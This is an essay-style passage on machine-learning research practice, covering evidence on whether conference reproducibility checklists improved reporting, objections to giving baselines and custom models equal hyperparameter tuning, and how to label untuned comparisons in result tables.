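The best evidence suggests that conference checklists haven't sped up improvements in reporting, though it doesn't settle the matter. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences for seven kinds of information, such as code, data splits and hardware. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But only 15 of the 35 trends (seven kinds of information at five conferences) were steeper after the checklists were introduced, about as many as chance would produce.

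At NeurIPS, one of the five conferences, it is easy to give the checklist too much credit for the rise in code sharing. Kapoor and colleagues note that about half of submissions came with code and data in 2018, and over 75% did after the checklist was introduced in 2019. But in Coakley and colleagues' data, the share of NeurIPS papers with open code was already rising by 5 points a year before the checklist, and it rose at the same rate afterwards. Their test compares only slopes, so it could miss a single jump in 2019. The main exception was hardware reporting, which had been nearly flat at NeurIPS and then rose by almost 12 points a year. A checklist may therefore help most when it asks for a specific fact that authors had been leaving out.

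Other evidence on checklists is mixed. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found signs that reporting improved after language-processing conferences introduced a checklist, though the improvement may then have stalled. Of the reviewers who gave feedback at those conferences, 77% found the checklist at least somewhat useful. At NeurIPS in 2019, only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), and researchers marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of the papers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that checklists rely on what researchers choose to disclose, so someone who invented the results could fill one in just as easily.

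These studies all measure reporting or opinions of the checklists, not whether authors started to tune their baselines as carefully as their own models, so the effect of such standards on accuracy gaps is unknown.

### Objections to equal tuning

Equal tuning takes a few hours of computing for 1,000 pictures, but it can be impractical for large models. Authors with larger datasets can tune fewer settings. Brigato and colleagues got their strong baseline by tuning only the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Authors who can't do even that much tuning can still publish if they limit their claim to the settings they ran.

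Nobody can make two search ranges exactly equal. A narrow range around good values makes any model look easy to tune, and Lourie and colleagues admit that they chose their own ranges partly by intuition. Akhtar and colleagues warn that giving each model the same number of trials doesn't equalize how well the ranges are covered or how long tuning takes. But authors can publish their ranges, and if the best setting lies at the edge of one, they should extend it and search again. That leaves some room for judgement, but much less than when one model has no search at all.

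A model that works well without tuning deserves credit for it, as some researchers argue. The left side of an accuracy-against-trials plot shows how well each model does with little tuning. In Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, a single random setting gave a loss 7.5% worse than the best in the pool for AdamW and 13.7% worse for Muon, so AdamW was less sensitive to its settings. But a custom network deserves less credit if it seems easy to tune only because its designers had already fitted its layers to one learning rate.

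Many practitioners just use the defaults, so they may not get the accuracy reported in a comparison of tuned models. Defaults can be a sensible choice. When Lourie and colleagues compared tuning the number of epochs for a language model with leaving it at its default, they found weak evidence that the default was better for the same computing time. On small image datasets, however, Brigato and colleagues found that their baseline did poorly with default settings, and that tuning it raised accuracy by more than most of the published leads they checked. A practitioner with such a dataset would probably gain more from tuning an ordinary network than from switching to the winner of an untuned comparison.

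### When an untuned comparison is the right one

Untuned models are the right ones to compare for estimating what a user will get from a single run with the recommended settings. The same applies to self-configuring software such as nnU-Net, because its automatic settings are part of the product. An untuned baseline can also be enough if a backbone with default settings beats a carefully tuned custom network, since tuning the backbone would most likely widen the gap.

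The label should appear in the table's caption, so that people who skip the methods section see it. It should give the source of each model's settings, the number of runs behind each score, and the amount of work that went into the custom design. A caption might read, "Accuracy with each model's published default settings, one run per model. We tuned none of the backbones. We trained 12 earlier versions of our own network." The text should then state only that one model beat another at those settings, not that its architecture is better.
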